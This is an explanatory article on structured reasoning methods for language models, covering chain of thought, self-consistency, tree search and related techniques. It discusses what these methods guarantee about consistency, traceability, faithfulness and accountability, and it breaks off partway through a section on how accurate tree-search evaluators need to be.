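# Structured reasoning methods for language models: what they guarantee about consistency and accountability

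## What is a structured reasoning method, and what would count as a guarantee?

A structured reasoning method organises a language model's work into explicit steps that a program or a person can inspect. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It normally answers a question in one unbroken passage. In some structured methods, the model proposes several next steps, and the method scores them and continues from the best one. In others, the model follows a procedure that people wrote beforehand, such as a decision tree, a flowchart, or a standard operating procedure (a company's written instructions for a routine task).

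People adopt these methods for different reasons. A mathematician may just want more correct answers, while an insurer may care more that the same claim would get the same decision tomorrow, that a record gives the reasons for the decision, and that someone is accountable if it was wrong. A method can achieve one of these goals without helping with the others.

### A returns procedure

An online shop might handle returns with three questions. Each question is a node, and the sequence of nodes a case passes through is that case's path.

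- **Node A.** Did delivery take place no more than 30 days ago? If not, refuse the return.
- **Node B.** Is the item faulty? If not, give store credit.
- **Node C.** Did the item cost more than 200? If so, send the case to human review; otherwise refund.

A customer asks to return an item that arrived 28 days ago and cost 240. The battery, she writes, "barely lasts an hour".

Nodes A and C each compare two numbers, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. Only node B needs judgement, and that judgement is uncertain because an hour may be normal for a small drone but a defect in a laptop, and customers exaggerate. The answer at node B also determines whether a person will check it. If the answer is "faulty", the case goes to node C and then to a person. If it is "not faulty", the customer gets store credit and no person looks at the case.

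### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a customer-support agent (an agent being a model that can also take actions, such as looking up an order). They give the agent four possible next tokens with invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The probability of token i with score z_i is

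p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the decoder strays from the top-scoring token. The scores stay the same in every column below, and only T changes (percentages are rounded).

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

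At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request outright in about 2. These runs then diverge further, because the model computes each token from the ones before it, and because the agent obtains the order's details only in the runs where it looks them up.

Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the top-scoring token each time (greedy decoding). In theory, the same input then always produces the same output, but many users cannot choose this option. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but it has no effect. Runs can also differ for reasons outside the decoder. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent may read a database that has changed between runs, which no decoder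 setting can prevent.

### Writing out the steps, and voting over them

The simplest way to get explicit steps from a model is to ask for them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, each giving its reasoning before the answer. One of their test questions concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got it right. The written steps themselves seem to have been partly responsible for the gain, which largely vanished when the researchers had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning or give its reasoning after the answer.

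*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour without worked examples. Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write out steps before answering without being told to.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency. This method samples many chains of thought for the same question, instead of just one, at a temperature above zero. It then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's 2022 PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method is still in use, but it needs answers that a program can count as the same or different, so it works for answers like "18 dollars"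 but not for essays.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains statistically why voting works. If each independent chain is right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough chains. The correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are spread across several alternatives.

Wrong answers cannot scatter at node B, because there are only two possible answers. Suppose the battery really is defective and the model reads "barely lasts an hour" as "not faulty" in 60% of its samples. One sample gives the right answer 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 independent samples gives it only about 2% of the time. Voting makes the model far more consistent but far less accurate on this case. The name "self-consistency" is therefore a little unfortunate. Wang and colleagues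 used agreement among chains to improve accuracy, which works only when the model's most common answer is correct.

### Who takes the branch

Voting compares chains only once they are complete, whereas search methods evaluate partial ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) treats each intermediate piece of text (a thought) as a branch of a tree that a program can extend, abandon or return to. A state is the problem plus the thoughts chosen so far. An evaluator, often the language model itself, scores states so that the program can choose which to keep. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) describes how a search program decides which state to extend next and calls the model only to propose thoughts and perhaps to score them. The program around the model is the controller.

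In the other family, people supply the steps and the branches, as the shop did. It then matters how the procedure reaches the model. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) call a structure advisory if the whole procedure is in the prompt and the model works out which step comes next, and enforced if a controller determines the order. In their own system, a server sends each new instruction only after the model reports that it has finished the previous one.

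The distinction is less sharp than the two words suggest. Schabert and Peters's server fixes the sequence of steps, but it does not yet choose between branches based on what a tool returned, which they leave to future work. To fully enforce the returns procedure, code would have to compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit and either move to node B or refuse the return. Code can also choose a branch based only on a model's output, as a search controller does when it follows the evaluator's scores. At node B, a controller that goes to node C whenever the model outputs "faulty" enforces the path, but the model still judges whether the item is faulty.

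### Five properties that come apart

**Correctness** means that the outcome is the one the facts and the policy call for. If the battery is defective, the correct outcome is human review. A model can reach that outcome without making any checks, in which case there are no checks to record. On a benchmark task modelled on banks' identity checks of customers, Schabert and Peters found that between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure in the prompt. They call these answers ungrounded.

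**Consistency** covers three properties. Run-to-run consistency means that a model gives the same result each time it receives the same input. Consistency across rewordings means that the result stays the same when the customer writes "dies after about an hour" instead. Logical agreement means that a model's answers to different questions don't contradict each other. A model that calls the battery defective and also confirms that the product works as described lacks logical agreement, and it may give the same contradictory answers on every run.

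*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ran at temperature zero, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs with exactly the same prompt and 57% with a slightly altered one. That measure counts any change of wording as a difference, so it overstates how often a decision would flip. Averages, by contrast, understate variation. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, with a success rate near 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the 43 requirements. A shop that tracked only its monthly refund rate would miss this kind of variation.

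None of the three kinds of consistency implies correctness, which is why *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) scores whether a model repeats its answer separately from whether the answer is right. For example, if a programmer types 20 instead of 30 at node A, the controller will wrongly refuse our customer every time.

A system has **traceability** if it stores a record of each run (a trace) that lets somebody else work out the inputs, steps, tool calls, scores and outputs. For consequential decisions, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) requires that an independent party be able to reconstruct the answer from the same inputs. A log of the model's prose does not meet this standard.

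A trace may also mislead if it lacks **faithfulness**, the degree to which the stated reasoning caused the answer. Suppose the trace says "one hour is well below the normal battery life for this product", but the customer's angry tone is what tipped the model towards "faulty". The trace then gives a false explanation of the answer, even if it is complete. Experiments have shown that models do produce such explanations. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open how to characterise the underlying computation. Faithful reasoning can still be bad reasoning. A model may state that an hour is normal for this product, answer "not faulty" for that reason, and be wrong because the manual promises ten hours.

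**Accountability** requires a person or body that must answer for the decision, and a way for those affected to contest it. Suppose the shop wrongly gives store credit, the customer appeals, and the manager responsible for returns reads the file, reverses the decision and apologises. The shop was accountable even though its first decision was wrong. The opposite case is probably more familiar, where a refusal is correct and fully logged but the customer can't reach anyone at the shop.

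### Guarantees and tendencies

A guarantee is a property that holds on every run because of how the system is built, under assumptions that can be stated. A measured tendency is a rate observed in a sample of runs. Even a perfect rate is not a guarantee, since a thousand independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000.

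Greedy decoding is an example of both. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, describes sending an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

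The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

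The 1,000 identical texts are good evidence that the repair worked, but the guarantee rests on the argument about addition. It holds only for the same model, prompt, hardware and software version, so it does not cover rewordings. It also does not ensure that the output is true. If the top-scoring token had been "Boston", all 1,000 texts would have wrongly placed Feynman in Boston.

It also slows inference. In the lab's speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, and adds a fixed seed (the number that starts the decoder's random draws) for each request, so that output can repeat even above temperature zero. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a matter of engineering and cost, with no fundamental barrier.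 That seems right for anyone who runs their own servers, but customers of a hosted model are limited to what the provider offers.

Guarantees also stop holding when their assumptions fail, as can happen in tree search. Classical search algorithms such as A* are proven to find the best solution if the estimate of the remaining cost never exceeds the true cost. Sharon notes that in a search over thoughts, neither the costs nor the estimates are naturally defined, and the same state may yield different next steps each time. One can still run the algorithm on a language model's scores, but the proof no longer applies.

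*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* makes the more general objection that if a model needs a deterministic shell before anyone can safely use it, it was the wrong thing to build on. I see little wrong with that objection for a capital reserve, where a formula exists. The returns procedure is a mixed case. Nodes A and C should never have been given to a language model, but Node B starts from a sentence in a customer's own words, and there is no formula to use instead.

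If code decides nodes A and C, the shop can promise that no return after day 30 gets a refund and that no item over 200 gets one without human review, whatever the model writes. The promise holds only if the code and the dates and prices on file are correct, and the model has no other way to issue a refund. If the same three rules are only in the prompt, nothing in the design stops the model from refunding the 240 without review, and the shop can rely only on a success rate. At node B, either design can offer only a success rate. The shop can measure how often the model's reading of a complaint matches a technician's, and that rate will hold for complaints like the ones it tested.

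## How does a model search through a tree of reasoning steps?

The returns procedure works because the shop already knows which questions to ask. Many problems don't come with a list of questions. Someone filling in a crossword tries a word, notices that it conflicts with another clue, erases it and tries a different one. Tree search lets a language model work in a similar way, while the controller keeps track of the alternatives.

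In the 1950s the computer scientists Newell, Shaw and Simon began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree, where every node is a partial solution and every branch is an operation that changes it. In May 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied this description to GPT-4, then the leading language model, in *Tree of Thoughts*.

### Four design choices

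The designer of a tree search has to decide how much text counts as one thought. A thought should be short enough for the model to produce several good, different options, and long enough for an evaluator to tell whether it helps. A whole book is too long to write coherently as one thought, and a single token is too short to judge. In Yao and colleagues' three tasks, a thought was a word for one crossword clue, one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a short plan for a piece of writing.

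The model also needs a way to propose thoughts. The program can sample independent replies to the same prompt, or it can ask for a list of different options in a single reply. Independent samples work well for long thoughts, such as essay plans, because they rarely turn out the same. If a thought is only a word or an equation, independent samples often repeat each other. A list avoids this because the model writes each option with the earlier ones in its context. However, Sharon warns that models trained to follow instructions tend to favor a few likely ideas, so a list can end up less varied than separate samples.

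The third choice is the evaluator. It can score each state on its own by asking the model for a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". For example, if the goal is to make 24 from 5, 5 and 14, a quick look ahead finds 5 + 5 + 14, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program can also show the model several states together, ask which is the most promising, and repeat the question to get a vote. Voting suits qualities such as the coherence of a passage, which are easier to compare than to score. However, as Sharon points out, a vote ranks only the states included in it, so it cannot compare them with states elsewhere in the tree.

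Earlier search programs used evaluators that programmers wrote by hand, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or that were learned through long training, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Asking a general language model to score the reasoning steps requires neither. The scores can be imperfect, but whether tree search helps at all depends on whether they are accurate enough to guide it.

The last choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used two simple ones. Breadth-first search moves down the tree one level at a time:

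1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For every state in the set, ask the model for up to k next thoughts. Each thought, added to its state, makes a new state.
3. Score all the new states.
4. Keep the b best and discard the rest. The number b is the width of the search.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain the planned number of thoughts, then have the model write out the answer from the best one.

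This version of breadth-first search is usually called beam search. It discards most states at each level and never returns to them, whereas a textbook breadth-first search would keep every state.

Depth-first search follows one line of thought as far as it will go:

1. Start from the problem.
2. Ask the model for next thoughts and sort them, most promising first.
3. Take the first untried thought and score the state it leads to.
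4. If the score is above a threshold, move to that state and return to step 2. If it is not, drop the state together with everything that would have followed from it (pruning), and return to step 3.
5. When a state has no untried thoughts left, go back to its parent (backtracking) and continue from step 3.
6. At the maximum depth, record the answer and backtrack. Stop when the budget of steps runs out.

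### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, and must make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. If a thought is one equation that combines two of the remaining numbers, a solution takes three thoughts.

Suppose the model's first proposals include 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The evaluator should label the second state "impossible", because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 gets closer to 24 than 13 × 13 ÷ 10 = 16.9. The controller then drops that branch and keeps the first.

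From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose both 4 + 4 = 8 and 10 − 4 = 6. The first leaves 8 and 10, which is another dead end. The second leaves 4 and 6, so the third thought is 4 × 6 = 24, and the full answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

A chain of thought that opens with 4 + 9 has already failed, because the model cannot take back that equation and continues from it. Such early failures seem common. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first equation.

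A short program can solve this game without a language model by trying every sequence of equations, which takes an instant. There are at most 36 possible first equations, 18 second ones and 6 third ones, or 3,888 sequences in total. The game is useful as a test because an early mistake can rule out a correct answer and because code can check any answer.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Yao and colleagues took 100 relatively hard games from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them. They ran GPT-4 at temperature 0.7 and had it rate every new state three times, each time as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

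| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9% |
| Answer revised up to 10 times, with feedback on whether it was correct | 27% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, width 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, width 5 | 74% |

The two rows with 100 chains differ only in how the final answer is picked. Self-consistency takes the most common answer, which helps little when the average chain is right 4% of the time. "Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the chains is right, so it assumes there is a way to recognise a right answer. Code can check the answers in this game, but many tasks have no such check.

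Most of the improvement over a single chain came at width 1, where the search keeps only the best state at each level and never backtracks. Comparing a few equations before committing to one raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 45%, and keeping the best five states at each level added another 29 points.

Taking the best of 100 chains is the fairer comparison, since it also uses a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues report that the tree search generated fewer tokens per game than the 100 chains (about 5,500 against 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

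On this game, proposing good equations mattered more than evaluating them well. The search solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed equations and the weaker GPT-3.5 evaluated them, 31% when the roles were reversed, and 19% when GPT-3.5 did both.

Tree search helped little on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score from 86% with chain of thought to 90%, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 82% to 83%. Yao and colleagues thought GPT-4 was limited on StrategyQA by missing knowledge, which searching through its own thoughts would not supply.

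In the writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given random sentence. It wrote five plans and voted for one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 gave the resulting passages an average coherence score of 7.56 out of 10, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Human judges also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred tree search in 41 pairs, chain of thought in 21 and neither in 38. This advantage is modest, and the judges were members of the research team.

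All of these figures describe the GPT-4 of spring 2023, before reasoning models arrived, so the starting point of 4% belongs to history.

### Crosswords with and without pruning

The crosswords show what pruning and backtracking each contribute. The program ran a depth-first search of at most 100 steps on each of 20 puzzles with 5 × 5 grids. After filling in each word, it worked out which letters the remaining answers had to contain and asked GPT-4 whether each remaining clue could still have an answer that fit. If GPT-4 judged any clue impossible, the program pruned that state.

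| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The difference between 20% and 5% is only three of the 20 puzzles, so the word scores are a better guide. By that measure, most of the improvement seems to have come from backtracking. Without it, the program kept filling in the most likely word and overwriting earlier ones, and it got only slightly more words right than chain of thought did.

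The effect of pruning was more mixed. Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, although it returned only one of them as its answer. The pruned search could not solve three of those four within 100 steps, probably because the evaluator had discarded the correct path. Yao and colleagues give the example of "agend", an obsolete word that GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda". Marking that answer as impossible would be an understandable mistake, but the search would never return to the paths that build on it.

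The program also missed some correct answers at the end of the search, because it returned the deepest state it had reached, whether or not that was the best one. If it had returned the best state it had visited, it would have solved seven puzzles instead of four.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Both algorithms so far rate a state when they reach it and never revise that rating. Monte Carlo tree search treats the rating as a first estimate and revises it as the search explores more of the tree. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this algorithm in a method called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). The paper tests RAP on several tasks, including Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which an agent moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks.

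RAP uses one language model in several roles, with a different prompt for each. The model proposes an action, such as picking up the orange block. It then describes how the blocks would be arranged afterwards, a role that Hao and colleagues call the world model. It also supplies part of the reward, a score for how good a step looks. The 2026 survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* identifies this reuse as RAP's innovation because it removes the need to train a separate reward model.

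The search runs in rounds, and each round has four phases.

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing one child at each node by a formula, until reaching a node that has no children yet.
2. **Expansion.** Have the model propose several actions from that node and predict the state that each would lead to. These states become its children.
3. **Evaluation.** Play on from there to the end of a plan, each time taking the action with the best immediate reward. (RAP's name for this phase is simulation.)
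4. **Backing up.** Use the rewards from this run to update the estimate for every step on the path back to the root.

The formula in the selection phase is UCT, for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. At state s, it picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(c) )

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the reward that follows action a in state s. N(s) is the number of earlier visits to state s, and N(c) is the number of visits to c, the child that action a leads to. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the weight w scales that bonus.

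Suppose the search has visited a state 10 times, three moves are possible from it, and w = 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Q | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | 0.70 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Pick up blue | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Pick up yellow | 0.40 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.92 |

The controller picks the yellow block because it has been tried only once, even though it has the worst record. Suppose the run ends with a reward of 0. If Q is a plain average, yellow's Q drops to 0.20 over two visits. The totals in the next round are then 1.33 for red, 1.39 for blue and 1.29 for yellow, so the search moves on to blue. With w = 0.2, the controller would have chosen red from the start, because the bonuses would have been too small to affect the choice.

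For mathematics problems, an action in RAP is a smaller question that helps answer the final one. To compute the reward, RAP takes the model's own estimate that the question is useful and the share of repeated samples that agree on its answer, raises each to an exponent, and multiplies the results. The two exponents add up to 1. A low score on either measure pulls the reward down more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal exponents, for example, a question that scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for agreement gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

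Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. The table shows the share of Blocksworld problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves required.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
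| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Across all the problems, the small model with search beat GPT-4 by about a third, though almost all of that lead came from the short problems. Ordinary code also helped the search by working out which moves were legal in the current state and rewarding states that met more of the goal's conditions. The models using chain of thought wrote their plans without this help, so the comparison measures the combined effect of search and a partly coded model of the puzzle. The language model still had to describe where the blocks stood after each move. If it got a block's position wrong, the code would list moves for the wrong arrangement.

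On GSM8K, where code could not help in this way, the advantage was smaller. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of problems with chain of thought, 46.8% with self-consistency over 10 chains and 48.6% with 10 rounds of RAP. Combining the answers from the different rounds by vote raised this to 51.6%. RAP's gain of two to five points over self-consistency is small given that each round takes many more calls to the model than a chain does.

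In a third test, PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and must also give the proof. RAP gave the right answer in 94.2% of cases and a fully correct proof in 78.8%, compared with 87.8% and 64.8% for chain of thought. Even with RAP's search, at least 15% of problems had a right answer but a faulty proof. These cases resemble the ungrounded answers that Schabert and Peters counted in their bank task.

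RAP only predicts the results of its actions. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes LATS, which runs a similar cycle for agents but carries the actions out. If the model writes a program, LATS runs it and includes the result in the next state. This removes the world model and its mistakes. The language model still rates each state by reasoning about it and then giving a score. The search stops as soon as an attempt completes the task.

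Backtracking is harder when the steps are real actions, because returning to an earlier node means restoring the environment to its earlier state. A programmer can reset a test folder as often as needed, but a shop could not let an agent issue a refund just to see whether it was a good idea.

### Merging branches

In a tree, each node has at most one parent, so two branches can never join, even when each has half of a good answer. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) removes this restriction. Its program can connect several thoughts, or the ends of several chains, to one new thought that combines them. It can also send a thought back to the model for revision, which appears in the graph as a loop.

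A program could, for example, sort a long list of numbers by splitting it into four parts, having the model sort each part, and then merging the results in pairs. No single branch of a tree would contain the whole sorted list. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), a survey, gives two reasons to merge. The first is to assemble the results of separate tasks, as in the sorting example, and the second is to get something better than any of the originals, as when a writer combines the opening of one draft with the ending of another.

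Whether the model or the code does the merging also matters here. A few lines of code can merge two sorted lists without losing a number, while a language model may drop one. But only the model or a person can combine two drafts of an essay.

### The same parts in the language of classical search

Researchers in search and planning have studied such algorithms for decades under other names. Sharon translates the parts of a tree of thoughts into their terms. The right-hand column shows how these terms apply to the Game of 24.

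| Classical term | What it does | Who does it in the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor function | Lists the states that can follow a state | The model, by proposing equations |
| Heuristic | Estimates how promising a state is, or how far it is from a solution | The model, with its "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" |
| Goal test | Decides whether a state is a solution | Code, by checking that the result is 24 |
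| Search algorithm | Chooses which state to extend next | Code |

Classical search also keeps track of the cost of the path so far, which is often just the number of steps.

The model here is stateless. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every prompt has to contain the problem and all the thoughts on the current path. The controller stores everything else, including the tree, the scores and the list of states still to explore. This makes it easy to keep a complete record of the search, but that record may not explain the answer.

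Sharon works through a small Blocksworld problem. Block A stands on B, B stands on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table with B on top of it, and C stands free. The model proposes three next moves:

- Put A on C. This is illegal because B is on top of A, so a validator (code that checks moves against the rules) removes it.
- Put C on B. This reaches the goal. The path has cost three moves and the estimated distance left is 0, for a total of 3.
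- Put B on the table. This has also cost three moves, and the model estimates that one more is needed, for a total of 4.

The controller takes the state with the lowest total, and a simulator confirms that C is now on B. The validator and the simulator are ordinary programs, so the model cannot override their checks. The model supplies only the proposals and the estimates of distance.

The example is simpler than most real systems because its heuristic counts moves. Usually the model rates how likely a state is to succeed, and a likelihood cannot simply be added to a number of moves. One conversion Sharon suggests is to divide 1 by the likelihood and subtract 1. A state with an even chance of success has a distance of 1, and a state with a 10% chance has a distance of 9. This orders the states sensibly, but a distance of 9 may not correspond to nine actual moves.

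Sharon also compared a dozen published designs, including RAP, LATS and the three from *Tree of Thoughts*. When solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, the designs tend to keep several states at each level and compare them. For longer problems, they tend to follow one path to its end before trying others, as depth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search do.

Every design that used a heuristic took it from a language model or another trained model, rather than computing it from an explicit model of the problem. This is one reason the proofs behind classical search do not carry over. The designs used code only for other tasks, such as checking finished answers. Even in the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to guess whether 10, 13 and 13 could still make 24, although a program could have settled it in at most 108 calculations.

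### Choosing the branches from a menu

A tree search is only useful if its branches differ. Designers usually rely on a high temperature for this, but the samples often express the same idea in slightly different words. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger et al., 2026) replaces random sampling with a choice from a set of action templates that people write in advance. Each template stands for a decision about the next step. For an argument in favour of banning single-use plastics, one part of a template might set the subtopic (the success of existing bans) and another the form (an example).

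At each state, a selector chooses several templates, much as an agent chooses a tool, and the model writes one step for each. An evaluator scores the new states, and the program keeps the best ones, as in breadth-first search. The selector can also choose to finish early, so the model doesn't add unnecessary steps.

The template controls the form of a step because the system writes the step's first words and the model has to continue from them. If the template calls for an example, the system begins the step with "For example". In one run, the model continued by citing California's ban.

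Bamberger and colleagues first tested whether this makes the results more varied. They had Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, write eight responses to each prompt in a creative-writing benchmark and counted how many were really different.

| Method | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| Chain of thought with the templates listed in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.76 |
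| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.24 | 4.94 |

Quality ratings also rose, from 2.40 for Tree of Thoughts to 3.73 at the higher temperature. The trees in this test had only one level, so the gain came from how the system branches, not from deeper search. Compared with the advisory version in the table's second row, enforcing the choice gave about 40% more variety at the lower temperature and about 30% more at the higher one.

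A second test measured how closely the model followed the templates. In 1,000 three-step arguments judged by GPT-5-mini, 99.7% of steps had the prescribed form and 87.8% kept to the prescribed subtopic. The difference probably arises because the system writes the opening words itself but only describes the subtopic to the model. Even the 99.7% is a measured rate rather than a guarantee, because the design fixes only the opening words. The model may follow "For example" with something that is not an example.

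The system logs the templates behind every argument, so Bamberger and colleagues could also study which choices go with good results. They generated 5,000 arguments, had language models judge pairs of them, and fitted a statistical model to the judgments. The order and combination of templates predicted quality better than a list of which templates appeared. They then used the statistical model to pick untried sequences, and the resulting arguments won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from random sequences and 68% of comparisons with the top 5% of the original set.

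The paper describes these findings as associations. The selector chooses each template based on the earlier ones, so a template may look effective only because it tends to follow a strong opening. The measure of quality is also imprecise. In a check with 288 people, GPT-5-mini matched the majority's choice 72% of the time, but any two people agreed only 56% of the time, which is not far above chance for a choice between two arguments.

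The system cannot look anything up, so it cannot check whether the Californian example is true. It also must write the beginning of the model's reply. Bamberger and colleagues note that the interfaces to GPT, Claude and Gemini do not allow this, which restricts the method to models people can run themselves.

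## When does tree search give better answers?

A tree search finds a good answer only if the model proposes the right steps and the evaluator keeps them. More computation helps with the proposals, since the controller can always request more, but it may not improve the evaluation, because an evaluator can misjudge the same step every time.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model always proposes a correct next step. If a search of width 1 keeps the correct branch 90% of the time at each level, its chance of reaching the solution is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to keep the correct branch about 98% of the time at each level. If the model proposed a correct step only 95% of the time, and the search still kept it 90% of the time, the chance of success would fall from 59% to 46%.

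A wider search tolerates more ranking errors, because the evaluator only has to place the correct branch among the best few. The table uses invented numbers for an evaluator that ranks the correct branch first 90% of the time, in the top two 97% of the time, and in the top five 99% of the time.

| Width | Survives 1 level | Survives 5 levels | Survives 10 levels | Survives 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
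| 1 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 2 | 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Width 5 takes about five times as many calls to the model. It also leaves five candidates to choose from at the end. If the evaluator chooses correctly 90% of the time, the 95% drops to 86%.

The table also assumes that mistakes at different levels are independent. Real evaluators have blind spots, like GPT-4's with the crossword answer "agend", and a branch rated impossible is dropped however wide the search is. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples can reduce random error but may leave a systematic error that all the samples share. In the returns example, a model that treats an hour as normal battery life would probably also give a high score to a branch containing that claim.

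### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this directly. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, write database queries for questions in plain English (from two test sets, Spider and Bird) and short Python programs for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. An evaluator scored the programs, and the researchers compared three ways of using the scores:

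- **Re-ranking** samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- **Iterative correction** has the model revise its best program for up to 10 rounds.
- **Tree search** builds a program one clause or line at a time. To score a partial program, it has the model finish the program and scores the result.

In the first experiment, a simulated evaluator compared each program's result with the correct one and computed a score s between 0 and 1. With a set probability it reported s, and otherwise it reported 1 − s, which made good programs look bad. When that probability was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90% its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because the model had to finish so many partial programs.

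The table shows how often each real evaluator of the time gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. Most scored below 90%, and guessing would get 50%.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown what each program returned | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

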